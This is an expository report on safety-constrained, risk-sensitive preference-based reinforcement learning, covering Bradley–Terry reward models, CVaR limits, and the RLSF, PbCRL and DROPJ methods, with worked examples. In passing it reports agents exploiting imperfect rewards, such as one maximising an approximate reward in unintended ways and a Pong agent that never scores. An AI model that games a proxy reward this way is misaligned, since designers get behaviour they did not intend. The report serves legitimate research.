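# Risk-sensitive preference-based reinforcement learning with safety constraints

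## Preferences, safety budgets and risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a driving program, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

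In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from many judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, instead of from a given reward. When people make the judgements, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) treats as a special case of the preference-based problem. The paper also notes that most work of either kind maximises average reward. The average can be high even when a small share of runs ends very badly, which makes it a poor objective for driving or health care. A method for such settings needs to limit how much harm the agent may do and give weight to rare bad outcomes.

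### From hand-written rewards to comparisons

Writing a reward function by hand can be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "the egg is scrambled" in those terms. Designers can easily write an approximate reward, but an agent that maximises it often behaves in ways they did not want. An agent can instead learn from demonstrations, but this fails for behaviour that people cannot perform themselves, such as controlling a body with many joints and a non-human shape. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot demonstrate or define it.

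Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the agent on the predictions of a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good each state and action is. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy produced trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in each episode) and learned to increase the predicted reward. The system cut pairs of one- to two-second segments from these trajectories and showed them to a labeller, who chose one, called a tie, or declared the pair impossible to compare. The system also refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

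With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior with no obvious reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. The agents did less well on Atari games, and in Qbert the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level. Each human-label result comes from a single run, so small differences from the other curves mean little.

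Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, which is a reason to ask labellers for comparisons. On the robotics tasks, models that predicted comparisons also worked much better than models that predicted scores, probably because the scale of reward varies so much there. On Atari, neither kind of model was consistently better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now introduces RLHF as a way to replace hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

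### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, nearly all of this work uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Suppose every item *i* has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so write $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the score $r_i$ be any number at all. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, with $R(\sigma)$ standing for the predicted reward summed over the segment, this gives

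$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Say one trajectory has a total score of 10 and another has 7. The gap is 3, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring trajectory with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95.

Training then looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss

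$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the labeller chose $\sigma^1$, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; a tie sets both to one half. In the example, a labeller who picks the trajectory with score 10 adds only 0.05 to the loss, while one who picks the other adds 3.05, and training responds to that surprise by narrowing the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate and takes away some of the mystery.

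The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 110 and 107 predict the same choices as scores of 10 and 7, so the two pairs cannot be distinguished however many comparisons are collected. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned reward to have mean zero and a constant spread, which is harmless when the agent only needs to know which behaviour is better. Halving the gap between two scores from 3 to 1.5 lowers the predicted preference for the higher-scoring option from 0.95 to 0.82. A large gap therefore indicates that labellers chose consistently, which they may do even when the difference between the options matters very little.

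For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the reward model as a proxy that should be judged by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces. It also warns against reading the model's raw score as an absolute measure of value. This warning matters more with safety constraints, because a safety limit is an absolute number.

### Safety as a budget

The standard way to write down a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action *a* in state *s*. A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget *d*. The task is to find the policy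 $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less, and with $\gamma = 1$ the sums are plain totals. If the cost is 1 whenever a robot is too close to a person and 0 otherwise, a budget of 5 allows five such steps per episode, on average. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

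The constraint limits the expected total, so a policy can satisfy it on average and still go far over budget in particular runs. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. An average limit does not prevent a single violation that may do permanent damage, such as a robot arm exceeding its torque limit. But learning under hard per-step limits is difficult, and engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter that overrides the policy. Researchers commonly use the expected-cost form.

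In the preference-based setting, the designer may have neither the cost function nor the budget. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) address this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, citing driving and navigation as tasks where the real safety requirement depends partly on human judgement. They also give a reason to distrust averages, which is that unsafe events tend to set off further unsafe events, so most runs have a low total cost and a few have a very high one. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in trouble for the next few seconds.

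For example, a delivery vehicle can take a short route or a long one. The short route always earns a reward of 10, and its cost is 0 in 90% of runs and 40 in the other 10%. The long route always earns 7 and costs 5. The budget is 5.

The expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4 for the short route and 5 for the long route. Both routes meet the budget and the short one earns more reward, so it is the optimal choice in the CMDP, even though it incurs a cost of 40 in one run out of ten.

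Tightening the budget does not make the long route optimal. With a budget between 4 and 5, only the short route qualifies, and below 4 neither does. Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting $\lambda$ times the expected cost from the reward, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The short route then scores $10 - 4\lambda$ and the long route $7 - 5\lambda$, so the short route scores higher for every $\lambda \geq 0$. Anyone who prefers the long route must be objecting to something that the expected cost leaves out.

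### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

It leaves out the tail. Two measures from finance describe the tail, but papers define both in conflicting ways. In this report, from here on, α is the size of the bad tail, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10% of outcomes. The bad tail is the upper tail for costs and the lower tail for rewards.

Value at risk (VaR) marks where the bad tail begins. For a random total cost *C*,

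$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{\, t : P(C \le t) \ge 1-\alpha \,\},$$

the smallest level that the cost stays within in at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost inside the tail. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk in control engineering, lists "expected shortfall", "average value-at-risk" and "expected tail loss" as other names for the same thing. When costs vary continuously, CVaR is simply the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. A definition that works for every distribution, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev and set out with this meaning of α in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), is

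$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_t \Big\{\, t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(C-t)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds *t*, or zero if it does not.

With α = 0.1, the short route has a VaR of 0 because its cost is 0 in exactly 90% of runs. For its CVaR, the formula gives *t* + 10 × 0.1 × (40 − *t*), which equals 40 for any *t* between 0 and 40. The long route has a cost of 5 in every run, so its VaR and CVaR are both 5.

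| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 7 |
| Expected cost | 4 | 5 |
| VaR of cost, worst 10% | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR of cost, worst 10% | 40 | 5 |

With a limit of 20 on the CVaR at the worst 10%, only the long route is acceptable. The short route wrongly appears safer under VaR because the accidents fall just beyond the VaR cutoff and so don't affect its value.

An example like this needs the general formula. "The mean of all costs at or above the VaR" gives the wrong answer for the short route, since every cost is at or above 0 and the mean of all of them is 4. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, average only the costs strictly above the VaR, which gives the correct value of 40 for the short route but fails on the long one, where no run costs more than 5. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*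 (2018) describes the same problem for discrete outcomes and solves it by counting only part of the probability exactly at the VaR.

A worked example in Kisiala's *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) shows the splitting and another fault of VaR. Two investments each lose 1,000 with probability 4%, never at the same time. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of zero, but the two together have a VaR of 1,000, so combining two investments that appear riskless under VaR produces a risky one. The worst 5% of outcomes for either investment consists of the 4% that lose 1,000 and another 1% that lose nothing, which makes its CVaR 800. The CVaR of the pair is 1,000, less than the 1,600 sum of their separate CVaRs. VaR is a bad basis for a limit on a vehicle that faces several separate hazards on one trip, because it can score each hazard as zero and miss their combined risk.

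The choice of α still matters a good deal, and a CVaR limit is not very informative without it. For the short route, the CVaR is 40 for α up to 0.1 and 4/α above that. At α = 0.2, the worst 20% of outcomes, it is 20, which just meets the limit. At α = 1 it is the mean, 4.

Papers make this worse by using the same letters for different things. Zhao and colleagues average the lower tail of reward and let α be the fraction of outcomes in that tail. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses α the same way and trains on the episodes whose returns fall below the α-quantile. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) averages the worst 100(1 − α)% of costs, so a larger α means a smaller tail. Prashanth and Fu write β for the confidence level and use α for the upper limit on risk.

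| Work | Tail | Notation for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | lower, reward | α = 0.1 |
| *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* | lower, return | α = 0.1 |
| *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* | upper, loss | α = 0.1 |
| Kisiala | upper, loss | α = 0.9 |
| *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* | upper, cost | α = 0.9 |
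| Prashanth and Fu | upper, cost | β = 0.9 |

All the figures above are for static risk, which applies the risk measure to the total over a whole episode, whereas nested risk applies it at every step.

### Changing the goal and limiting the means

Prashanth and Fu observe that a risk measure can go into the objective or into the constraint. The two approaches are easy to confuse because both produce cautious agents. A risk-averse policy maximises something other than the average reward, such as the CVaR of reward, whereas a constrained policy may still maximise the average, but only among policies that stay within the limit.

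In the two-route example, aversion to low reward does not reduce accidents. Suppose the vehicle maximises the CVaR of its reward at the worst 10%. The short route earns 10 in every run, so its CVaR is also 10, against 7 for the long route. The risk-averse vehicle therefore takes the short route and incurs the cost of 40 as often as a risk-neutral one would, because accidents do not affect its reward.

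One could subtract the cost from the reward and be risk-averse about the result. If each unit of cost takes away one unit of reward, the worst 10% of runs on the short route score 10 − 40 = −30 and the long route scores 2, so the long route is preferred. At an exchange rate of 0.05, the scores are 8 and 6.75, so the short route is preferred. The preference switches at a rate of about 0.086. Somebody has to choose the exchange rate, and few people have a considered view on how many units of delivery reward a near miss is worth.

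Someone also has to choose the limit. Prashanth and Fu argue that a limit is often more intuitive than a risk-aversion parameter, and give the example of a traffic controller who can ask for a delay of under an hour with 99% likelihood. This seems right for many engineering problems, where a regulator or an insurer already thinks in limits, but less obviously so when the cost comes from human comparisons and its units have no clear meaning.

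Constraints can also leave a problem with no solution. For example, a limit of 4 on the CVaR at the worst 10% rules out both routes. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the constraints. An agent that maximises a risk-averse objective, by contrast, always has a best option, even if every option is bad. Constraints also give no advantage to a policy whose risk is well below the limit. With the limit at 20, a route with a CVaR of 19 and slightly more reward would beat the long route, whose CVaR is 5.

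A designer can use both a risk-averse objective for reward and a tail limit on cost. Readers can't tell from the word "risk-sensitive" in a paper's title which of the two the method uses, or to which quantity it applies.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

CVaR averages over the tail of a distribution. So far, that distribution has described how runs of the same route differ. Papers on learned rewards often apply CVaR to quite different distributions and call them all "uncertainty".

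In the two-route example, the randomness is in the environment. Even an agent that knows the road perfectly incurs a cost of 40 on one in ten runs of the short route. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) describes it as an irreducible property of the problem. The paper contrasts it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks as the agent gains experience.

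The most important unknown in preference-based learning is the reward. Suppose three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the same comparisons, score the short route at 14, 10 and 6. The average is 10, as before, but the spread shows that the labels do not yet determine the route's reward. More comparisons involving short routes would narrow the spread but would not change the accident rate. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, a small group of models fitted in this way, and sent labellers the clips on which the models disagreed most. They called the method crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random.

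This lack of knowledge tends to be worst in the states the agent ends up visiting. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Uneven data causes similar problems in fixed datasets. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) takes the varying number of samples in preference data as its starting point.

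Labels can also conflict. The same person may answer the same question differently on a different day, and different people may want different things. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. In the earlier example, that lowers the predicted preference for the better trajectory from 0.95 to about 0.91, and no gap in score can push the prediction above 0.95. Differences between people are harder to handle than slips. *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* and *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) both consider labellers with different backgrounds. In the 2024 paper, Xu, Yue and colleagues warn that the resulting noise can lead to unstable or unsafe behaviour.

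Collecting more labels helps measure this kind of disagreement but doesn't resolve it. The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent it. If half the labellers always prefer the short route and half always prefer the long one, the best-fitting difference between the routes' scores is zero, the same as if every labeller were indifferent.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed together. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) estimates variation in preferences and lack of knowledge separately, but notes that the two are usually hard to tell apart. It treats high uncertainty from either source as a reason to filter out the data. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) combines them deliberately. It trains a policy on an ensemble of environment models with a risk-averse objective, which penalises actions with highly random results and actions for which the models predict different results.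 Combining the two is defensible for an agent that must act now on the data it has, since a bad outcome is just as bad whichever source it came from. But it is a poor guide to what to do next, because ten thousand more labels would help with the scores of 14, 10 and 6 but not with the one run in ten that has a cost of 40.

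## Learning a safety cost from comparisons and safety labels

For many tasks, nobody can write down the cost function that a CMDP needs. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give self-driving as an example. The reward can be as simple as the time taken to reach the destination, but the cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other kind of bad driving, and people disagree about some of these. It would also have to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which makes it computationally demanding in a detailed simulator.

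Some researchers infer the constraint from expert demonstrations, assuming that the experts obey it. Demonstrations have the same drawback here as in learning rewards, so other researchers ask people to judge examples of behaviour instead.

### Why comparisons cannot locate the budget

The Bradley–Terry model works for costs if the sign is reversed, since labellers prefer the trajectory that costs less. Let $\hat C(\tau)$ be the learned total cost of a trajectory $\tau$, and let $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the logistic function. Then

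$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = S\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big).$$

Suppose three trips have safety costs of 2, 4 and 7, and the budget is 5. Adding 3 to each cost gives 5, 7 and 10. As with rewards, the differences stay the same and so do the predicted preferences. But the number of trips within the budget falls from two to one. Subtracting a constant instead can make a dangerous policy look acceptable.

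Li and colleagues fix the zero point with safety labels. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose true cost is exactly the budget, and they set the learned cost of that trajectory to 0. A trajectory is safe if a labeller would prefer it to the imaginary one, so

$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = S\big(0 - \hat C(\tau)\big) = S\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big).$$

A learned cost of 1 means a 27% chance of the label "safe", and a learned cost of −1 means a 73% chance. The constraint on the policy becomes $\mathbb{E}[\hat C] \le 0$, and nobody has to specify a numerical budget.

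In the example, the labels are "safe", "safe" and "unsafe", so the limit is between 4 and 7. Only labels on trips close to the limit can narrow that range.

Labelling is also demanding. In a typical navigation task, the labeller must judge whether an episode of 1,000 steps stayed within a budget of 20 collisions. In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, a program that knew the true cost and the true budget produced the labels. A person would be more likely to judge whether the run seemed acceptable, and would then be setting the budget as well as applying it.

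Labellers must also judge safety separately from task success. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier methods for depending on this separation. It instead uses preferences that mix several objectives in unknown proportions, which are probably closer to what people give when asked only which clip is better.

### Learning which steps are unsafe

Chirra and colleagues had already learned a cost from yes-or-no answers in 2024, with a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). They assumed that the designer knows the budget and that each step costs either 0 or 1. An evaluator views a trajectory divided into segments and says whether each segment is safe. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. RLSF is a form of classification and involves no comparisons, although Li and colleagues describe it as a Bradley–Terry method.

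If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a step is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of $p(s,a)$ over its steps. This product is hard to train on because it can become tiny over a long segment. If each step has a 99% chance of being safe, a 1,000-step segment has a 0.004% chance. Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients either exploded or vanished.

They therefore gave every step the label of its segment and trained an ordinary classifier on the steps. If a step occurs *g* times in safe segments and *b* times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

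$$p(s,a) = \frac{g}{g+b},$$

and the step gets a cost of 1 when this is below one half. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so the classifier always catches it. A harmless step can be misclassified. Suppose ten segments include the same quiet stretch of road just before a dangerous junction, and six of them end in a near miss. The estimate for the quiet stretch is 0.4, so the system treats it as unsafe.

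The errors only overestimate the cost, so a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. This guarantee requires correct labels and feedback on every state. The overestimates also make the policy too cautious, and they can persist because the policy avoids regions where the learned cost is too high and never collects the feedback that would correct it. If the learned cost is too low somewhere, the policy goes there and the evaluator corrects the error.

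Shorter segments reduce the error, but only single-step segments are guaranteed to remove it. Chirra and colleagues used single steps for driving and for the obstacle tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The obstacles there are small and contact is brief, so a label on a whole episode gives little information about which step was unsafe. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

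To reduce the number of queries, RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough states that have not appeared in earlier feedback. Queries become rarer as training goes on. In one test, this rule used about 1,950 queries and did better than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000. The hardest tasks still required a lot of labelling. In the Goal task, where a small robot drives to a target among obstacles, the evaluator saw about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps. At one label per step, that is about 7.9 million labels, which a script supplied.

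With those labels, RLSF worked well. On Goal, its average return was 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, within the budget of 40. The best run of an agent trained on the true cost had a return of 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. A cost function learned with the small robot also worked for a four-legged one, which had a cost of 37.3, compared with 40.9 when trained on the true cost, though its return was somewhat lower. On Car Circle, a task with one label per episode, RLSF's return was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with the true cost. Chirra and colleagues attributed the lower return to the overestimated cost and found that a looser budget raised the return. But someone has to choose the new budget, and the safety guarantee no longer holds if it is too loose.

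### Correct labels and a wrong average

Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) developed Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL) to learn from whole trajectories without this excess caution. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model learns which trajectory costs more, but the constraint depends on the average cost, which a cost model can get wrong even if it gets every comparison right.

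For example, suppose the budget is 3. The short delivery route has an average cost of 4, so it exceeds the budget. Its true cost minus the budget is −3 in the 90% of runs without an accident and 37 in the 10% with one, averaging +1. Now suppose the cost model assigns −2 to the clean runs and +2 to the accidents. It ranks every pair correctly and gives every run the correct sign. But the route's average under this model is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6, so the agent treats the route as well within the budget.

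Li and colleagues argue that this is the usual outcome. True costs have a long upper tail, but the costs a Bradley–Terry model learns are distributed roughly symmetrically. The learned average is then too low, so the policy takes too much risk.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows costs to have any distribution, including an asymmetric one, because its logistic curve only describes how often labellers choose each option. But training could plausibly shorten the tail of the learned costs. Once the model assigns a trajectory a high probability of being unsafe and ranks it correctly, raising its cost further hardly changes the loss. A run with 300 collisions may therefore get a cost only slightly higher than one with 100.

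The evidence for the claim is mostly experimental. Li and colleagues compared each learned cost distribution with the true one using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a smaller distance means a more accurate learned distribution. The plain Bradley–Terry baseline adapts Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training.

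| Task | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

In Push the robot must also move a box, and in Button it must press the right button while obstacles move around it. PbCRL and the plain model differed little in how accurately they told safe from unsafe trajectories. On Goal, PbCRL scored 87% and the plain model 85%. On Button the plain model was slightly more accurate, at 82% against 80%, even though its cost distribution was much further from the true one, so checking accuracy alone would miss that error.

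Li and colleagues allowed every method 20,000 queries, which would cover only 20 episodes of Goal at one label per step. They attribute RLSF's poor fit to overestimation from long segments, a weakness Chirra and colleagues had already described. The 68.1 in the RLSF column therefore reflects how RLSF does with coarse labels, and does not measure the version that did well on Goal with millions of fine ones.

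### The dead zone

PbCRL's main remedy is a small change to the loss on safety labels. With $\epsilon = 1$ for a safe trajectory and $\epsilon = 0$ for an unsafe one, the loss for each trajectory is

$$-\Big[\epsilon \log S\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big) + (1-\epsilon)\log S\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big)\Big].$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the ordinary loss. When $\delta$ is positive, the loss for an unsafe trajectory is small only if its score is well above $\delta$, rather than well above 0. Li and colleagues call the interval from 0 to $\delta$ the dead zone.

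For an unsafe trajectory, the gradient of this loss with respect to the learned cost is $S(\hat C - \delta) - 1$. At a learned cost of 0, it is $S(0) - 1 = -0.5$ without a dead zone and $S(-1) - 1 = -0.73$ with $\delta = 1$. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the cost, and the dead zone makes this upward push almost one and a half times as strong. At a learned cost of 3, the gradients weaken to −0.05 and −0.12, but the dead zone more than doubles the push.

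Li and colleagues then prove that the effect lasts. If two copies of an unsafe trajectory start with the same cost, the copy trained with the dead zone has a higher cost after one step. The update preserves order as long as the learning rate is below 4, which any normal setting satisfies, so that copy's cost stays higher at every later step. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier upper tail, meaning more of it lies above any given positive level.

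A heavier tail may still be wrong. Raising the cost of every unsafe trajectory by the same small amount would also satisfy the conclusion, but a symmetric bump shifted to the right is still symmetric. A similar argument limits the size of the increase. The dead-zone update acts on $\hat C - \delta$ exactly as the ordinary update acts on $\hat C$, and $\hat C - \delta$ starts lower, so it remains lower. The dead zone therefore raises an unsafe trajectory's cost by less than $\delta$. In the delivery example, $\delta = 1$ could raise the accident score from 2 to almost 3, which changes the average from −1.6 to about −1.5. The agent would still accept the route, because the average becomes positive only when the score exceeds 18.

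The proof also treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number that only the safety loss affects. In practice a neural network produces all the costs from shared weights, and the comparisons pull on them as well. The experiments therefore have to carry most of the argument. Li and colleagues tried four values of $\delta$ in the pre-training stage:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
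| Goal: distance from true distribution | 38.9 | 33.5 | 16.8 | 29.1 |
| Goal: true cost (budget 20) | 28.05 | 27.46 | 18.50 | 16.49 |
| Goal: return | 24.55 | 24.79 | 23.41 | 22.51 |
| Push: distance from true distribution | 36.1 | 35.8 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
| Push: true cost (budget 35) | 42.50 | 40.26 | 34.86 | 30.91 |
| Push: return | 4.15 | 3.81 | 3.20 | 2.96 |

Without the dead zone, both policies exceed the budget, but with $\delta = 1$ both stay within it. At $\delta = 2$ the distribution is distorted in the opposite direction, and the policy gives up some return to be safer than the budget requires. This problem again doesn't show up in accuracy, which on Goal is highest, at 88%, for $\delta = 2$.

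The results do not help much with choosing $\delta$ on a new task. Li and colleagues identified 1 as the best value by comparing against the true costs, but a designer who had those would not need to learn them. They also tried giving the plain model a stricter budget instead, which lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance of return and safety. They object that in practice the budget is hidden in the labels, so a designer would not know how far to tighten it, but the same objection applies to choosing $\delta$. One value of $\delta$ did work best on both tasks, though two tasks and four values are limited evidence.

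### Rewarding variation in cost

A cost model can be accurate and still give the policy little to learn from, if it assigns nearly the same cost to everything. Li and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards variation:

$$L_{\text{SNR}} = -\zeta\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C(\tau))}{H(p(\mu))}.$$

They call it a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) loss. The signal is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, the noise is the entropy *H* of the preference labels, and $\zeta$ sets the weight. Entropy is highest when the possible labels are equally common.

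The argument for the term is based on the policy gradient. The gradient of expected cost equals the covariance between a trajectory's cost and the gradient of its log-probability under the policy. The variances of these two quantities limit their covariance, so more variance in cost raises the largest possible gradient. But it doesn't necessarily raise the actual gradient, and variance can increase without adding information. Multiplying every cost by ten, for instance, raises the variance a hundredfold but doesn't change which trajectories cost more.

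The denominator is also a doubtful measure of noise. The label records whether the labeller preferred the first or the second trajectory. If the order within each pair is random, each of the two labels appears about half the time, so the entropy is close to its maximum even when the labellers never make a mistake.

The total loss, which adds this term to the comparison loss and the dead-zone loss, also has no minimum. If all the costs grow by some factor, those two losses grow at most in proportion to it, while the variance term becomes more negative in proportion to its square. Training works only because $\zeta$ is small and the optimiser stops early.

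In the Goal task, where the budget is 20, the term helps at one setting and ruins training at another:

| | ζ = 0 | ζ = 0.00001 | ζ = 0.001 | ζ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, mid-training | 22.1 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 3.8 |
| Cost, mid-training | 24.8 | 24.5 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| Return, end | 20.7 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 6.5 |
| Cost, end | 18.4 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 21.9 |

At the chosen weight of 0.001, the policy gets within the budget by mid-training and ends with 13% more return than without the term. The final cost is practically unchanged, so the term seems to speed up learning more than it improves the final result. At ten times that weight, the return collapses, as expected, because the loss can always be lowered by inflating the costs.

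### Pre-training and recalibration

PbCRL uses 18,000 of its 20,000 queries before policy training begins, and keeps $\delta$ fixed during this stage. It uses the remaining 2,000 on trajectories from the policy as it learns, because the policy soon visits situations that the first dataset covers poorly. The main advantage is that labellers can do most of the labelling in advance and needn't be available throughout training.

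The experiments make the first stage easier than it would be in practice. The early trajectories came from an agent trained with PPO-Lag, which serves as the oracle baseline because it has the true cost. Such an agent spends much of its time close to the budget, where safety labels are most informative. A designer with no cost function would have to get trajectories from somewhere else.

In the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$. For each new batch, it compares the share of trajectories to which the cost model assigns a value above 0 with the share that labellers call unsafe. $\delta$ should fall if the model predicts too many violations and rise if it predicts too few. Li and colleagues use the squared difference between the two shares as a loss and update $\delta$ by gradient descent.

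It is hard to see how this update rule can work as written, because the predicted share is a count of costs above 0 and $\delta$ does not appear in it. Changing $\delta$ affects the count only later, after the cost model has trained on the new loss. Even then, the count changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The appendix repeats the rule without giving a smooth substitute for the count. Moving $\delta$ up or down according to the sign of the difference would do what the text describes, but that would be a different algorithm from the one in the equations.

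Matching the shares also leaves the original problem unsolved. In the delivery example, the model correctly predicts that 10% of runs are unsafe, so the recalibration changes nothing. The model is wrong about how bad those runs are, which yes-or-no labels don't measure.

The PbCRL paper lists noise-free feedback as a limitation and tests what happens when some preference labels are wrong. On Goal, the distance between PbCRL's cost distribution and the true one rises from 16.8 with perfect labels to 24.5 with 5% noise and 36.8 with 10%. The plain model's distance rises from 42.7 with perfect labels to 60.1 with 10% noise. At 30% noise, PbCRL is slightly worse than the plain model, at 82.8 against 79.6. A noise level of 10% is not extreme, since Christiano and colleagues assumed that their labellers answered at random 10% of the time. In a driving task with a blocked road, the two models are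 almost level even with perfect labels, at 5.9 and 6.0, so any advantage PbCRL has in that task does not come from a cost distribution that is closer to the true one on this measure.

### Preferences with reasons

A labeller can also explain a choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collect a reason with each preference and use it to weight that preference. Their method, DROPJ, puts safety into the reward and has no separate cost function or budget.

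The method first uses recorded drives to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. A person then drives inside this learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose. This puts no real car at risk, but the recordings must include some past failures or controlled mistakes for the simulator to learn from. Next, the person views pairs of short clips and labels each clip as safe or unsafe. The person picks the better clip only if both are safe.

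The system converts the answers into preference labels between 0 and 1. If only the first clip is safe, the label is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, it is 0.75. If both are unsafe, it is 0.5, the same as a tie. The system fits a reward model to these labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, then plans by simulating many action sequences and picking the one with the highest predicted reward.

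In the Bradley–Terry model, the weights determine the target gap in total reward. For a pair with label $\mu$, the loss is lowest when this gap is $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$, which is 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 3.9 for a label of 0.98. A label of 1 has no finite target, so training keeps widening the gap. In effect, the designer chooses how much speed to trade for safety by setting the weights.

Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that this makes the reward model prioritise safety. The proof shows that when the model favours neither option, a safety-related label produces a larger gradient (0.5 versus 0.25). This affects how the reward model is trained but does not limit what the agent does. An agent that maximises total reward can still drive over the grass if the shortcut increases that total.

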